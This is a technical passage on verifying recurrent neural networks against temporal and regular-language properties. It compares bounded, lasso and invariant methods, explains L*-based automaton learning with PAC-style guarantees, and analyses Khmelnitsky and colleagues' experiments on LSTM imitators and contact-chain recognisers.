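A table in the same paper compares lasso search with checking paths up to a fixed length and with finding an inductive invariant, for four kinds of temporal logic property. "Until" means that φ eventually holds and ψ holds at every step before then. "Release" means that φ holds up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, or forever if ψ never does. The table below shows which answers each method can establish.

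| Property | Bounded paths | Lasso | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always φ | False | None | True |
| Eventually φ | True | False | False |
| ψ until φ | True or false | False | False |
| ψ releases φ | True or false | Unclear | True |

An entry means only that the method can settle some properties of that kind. The method may return "unknown" on the rest, so no entry is a claim of completeness in the sense used here.

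Most entries follow from what a finite path can show. A bounded check can refute "always φ" but not prove it, and can prove "eventually φ" but not refute it. Refuting "eventually φ" requires an infinite run that never reaches φ, which a lasso can provide. An invariant that contains no state satisfying φ shows that every run avoids φ, so this method cannot work when only some runs do. Any run that never reaches φ also violates "ψ until φ", which explains the matching entries in the "eventually" and "until" rows.

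The unclear entry comes from a contradiction in the paper. The table's caption gives "release" as an example of a property that lasso search cannot handle, but the proof of Theorem 4 describes a way to refute a release property. The method looks for a lasso on which ψ never holds, then for a failure of φ within some number of steps, and concludes that the property is false. This repeats the earlier mistake, because the two findings may come from different runs. Suppose that on one run φ always holds and ψ never does, and on another both hold at step 0 and φ fails at step 1. Each run satisfies "ψ releases φ", but the method would report a violation. If φ and ψ are simple conditions on the state, refuting the property doesn't require a lasso, because φ has to fail before ψ has released it, and a bounded check can find that failure.

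### Learning an automaton from the network

Some methods do not use the network's weights. They treat the network as accepting or rejecting words over a finite alphabet, and they describe the permitted words with a finite automaton. The property to verify is that the network accepts only permitted words, whatever their length.

These methods build on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown set of words through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular word is in the set, and running the network gives the answer. After enough membership queries, L\* proposes an automaton and makes an equivalence query, which checks whether the automaton accepts exactly the words in the set. If it doesn't, the answer must include a word that the automaton classifies wrongly. When a finite automaton can describe the set and every answer is correct,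 L\* halts with the smallest such automaton.

Answering an equivalence query exactly is as hard as verifying the network at every length, so tools test random words instead. L\* may run forever if no finite automaton matches the network. Mayr and Yovine, who applied a version of L\* to neural networks in 2018, therefore limited the number of states and the length of the words. If their search reaches a limit before a proposed automaton passes the random test, the test's guarantee does not apply to that automaton.

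Khmelnitsky and colleagues bring in the property during the learning. Each round of their method has up to three steps:

1. L\* proposes an automaton, and a standard algorithm checks exactly whether it accepts a forbidden word.
2. If it does, the tool runs that word on the network. If the network accepts it too, the tool reports a counterexample. If not, L\* uses the word to correct the automaton.
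3. If the automaton accepts no forbidden word, the tool draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. L\* learns from any such word. If there is none, the tool reports "property satisfied".

The counterexample is certain, and because the tool ran the actual program, rounding cannot invalidate it on the same software and hardware. "Property satisfied" is a statistical result. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove that, with confidence at least 1 − γ,

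P(the network accepts w, and w is forbidden) < ε

where w is a random word. After each letter the word continues with probability 1 − p, so its average length is 1/p − 1.

This is because, if the probability of drawing a revealing word were ε or more, n independent draws would all miss with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability of missing therefore falls below γ once n reaches ln(1/γ)/ε. With ε = γ = 0.0005, as in the experiments, that is 15,202 words. The tool repeats the test after each correction, so it allows an error probability of γ/2 in the first test, γ/4 in the second and so on, for a total of at most γ. The first test then needs 16,589 words, and each later test needs about 1,386 more than the one before.

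A violation probability below 0.0005 does not prove that a property holds at every length, and the violations it allows depend on how the tool draws its words. With five equally likely letters and p = 0.01, the average length is 99. Any particular two-letter word then has a probability of 0.00039, so the network could accept a forbidden one and still meet the bound. Words of 757 letters or more have a total probability just under 0.0005, so a network that accepted every forbidden word that long or longer, and no shorter one, would also meet the bound.

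The experiments used 30 random automata with up to 30 states. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained an LSTM network to imitate each one and derived 138 specifications that a perfect imitation would satisfy. They compared three methods, with a limit of 10 minutes per run:

| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time (s) | Average length of counterexample | Average number of membership queries |
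|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learn an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking while learning was the fastest and gave short counterexamples, but it missed errors that sampling found. If the average of 21 seconds covers all 138 runs, at most four can have timed out. The tool must then have reported "property satisfied" at least 25 times. Sampling found no error for only 16 specifications, so at least nine of those reports were for networks with a known violation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows for rare violations.

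The guarantee for sampling alone was even harder to obtain. The published formula for the number of samples, log(2/ε)/(2γ²), appears to swap ε and γ compared with Hoeffding's inequality, on which it relies. The swap makes no difference here because ε and γ are equal, and the formula gives about 16.6 million words. Testing that many at the average speed in the table would take about an hour and a half, so the sampling runs that found no error probably ended at the 10-minute limit, without the guarantee.

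In a second experiment, seven networks learned to recognise chains of contact between people, which could help to trace an epidemic. They averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but all three methods found errors in all seven. Checking while learning took 0.41 seconds on average, and every counterexample it found was two people long. The valid chains in the training data had between 5 and 15 people, so these errors were at lengths the training data did not cover.

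A learned automaton can also suggest how to lengthen a counterexample. In one case the network wrongly accepted the word abcee, and the letters abce formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found such families for 81 of the 109 counterexamples, counting a loop if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions gave an error. Each wrongly accepted word is a certain violation at its own length, but the test does not prove that the pattern continues beyond 100 repetitions.
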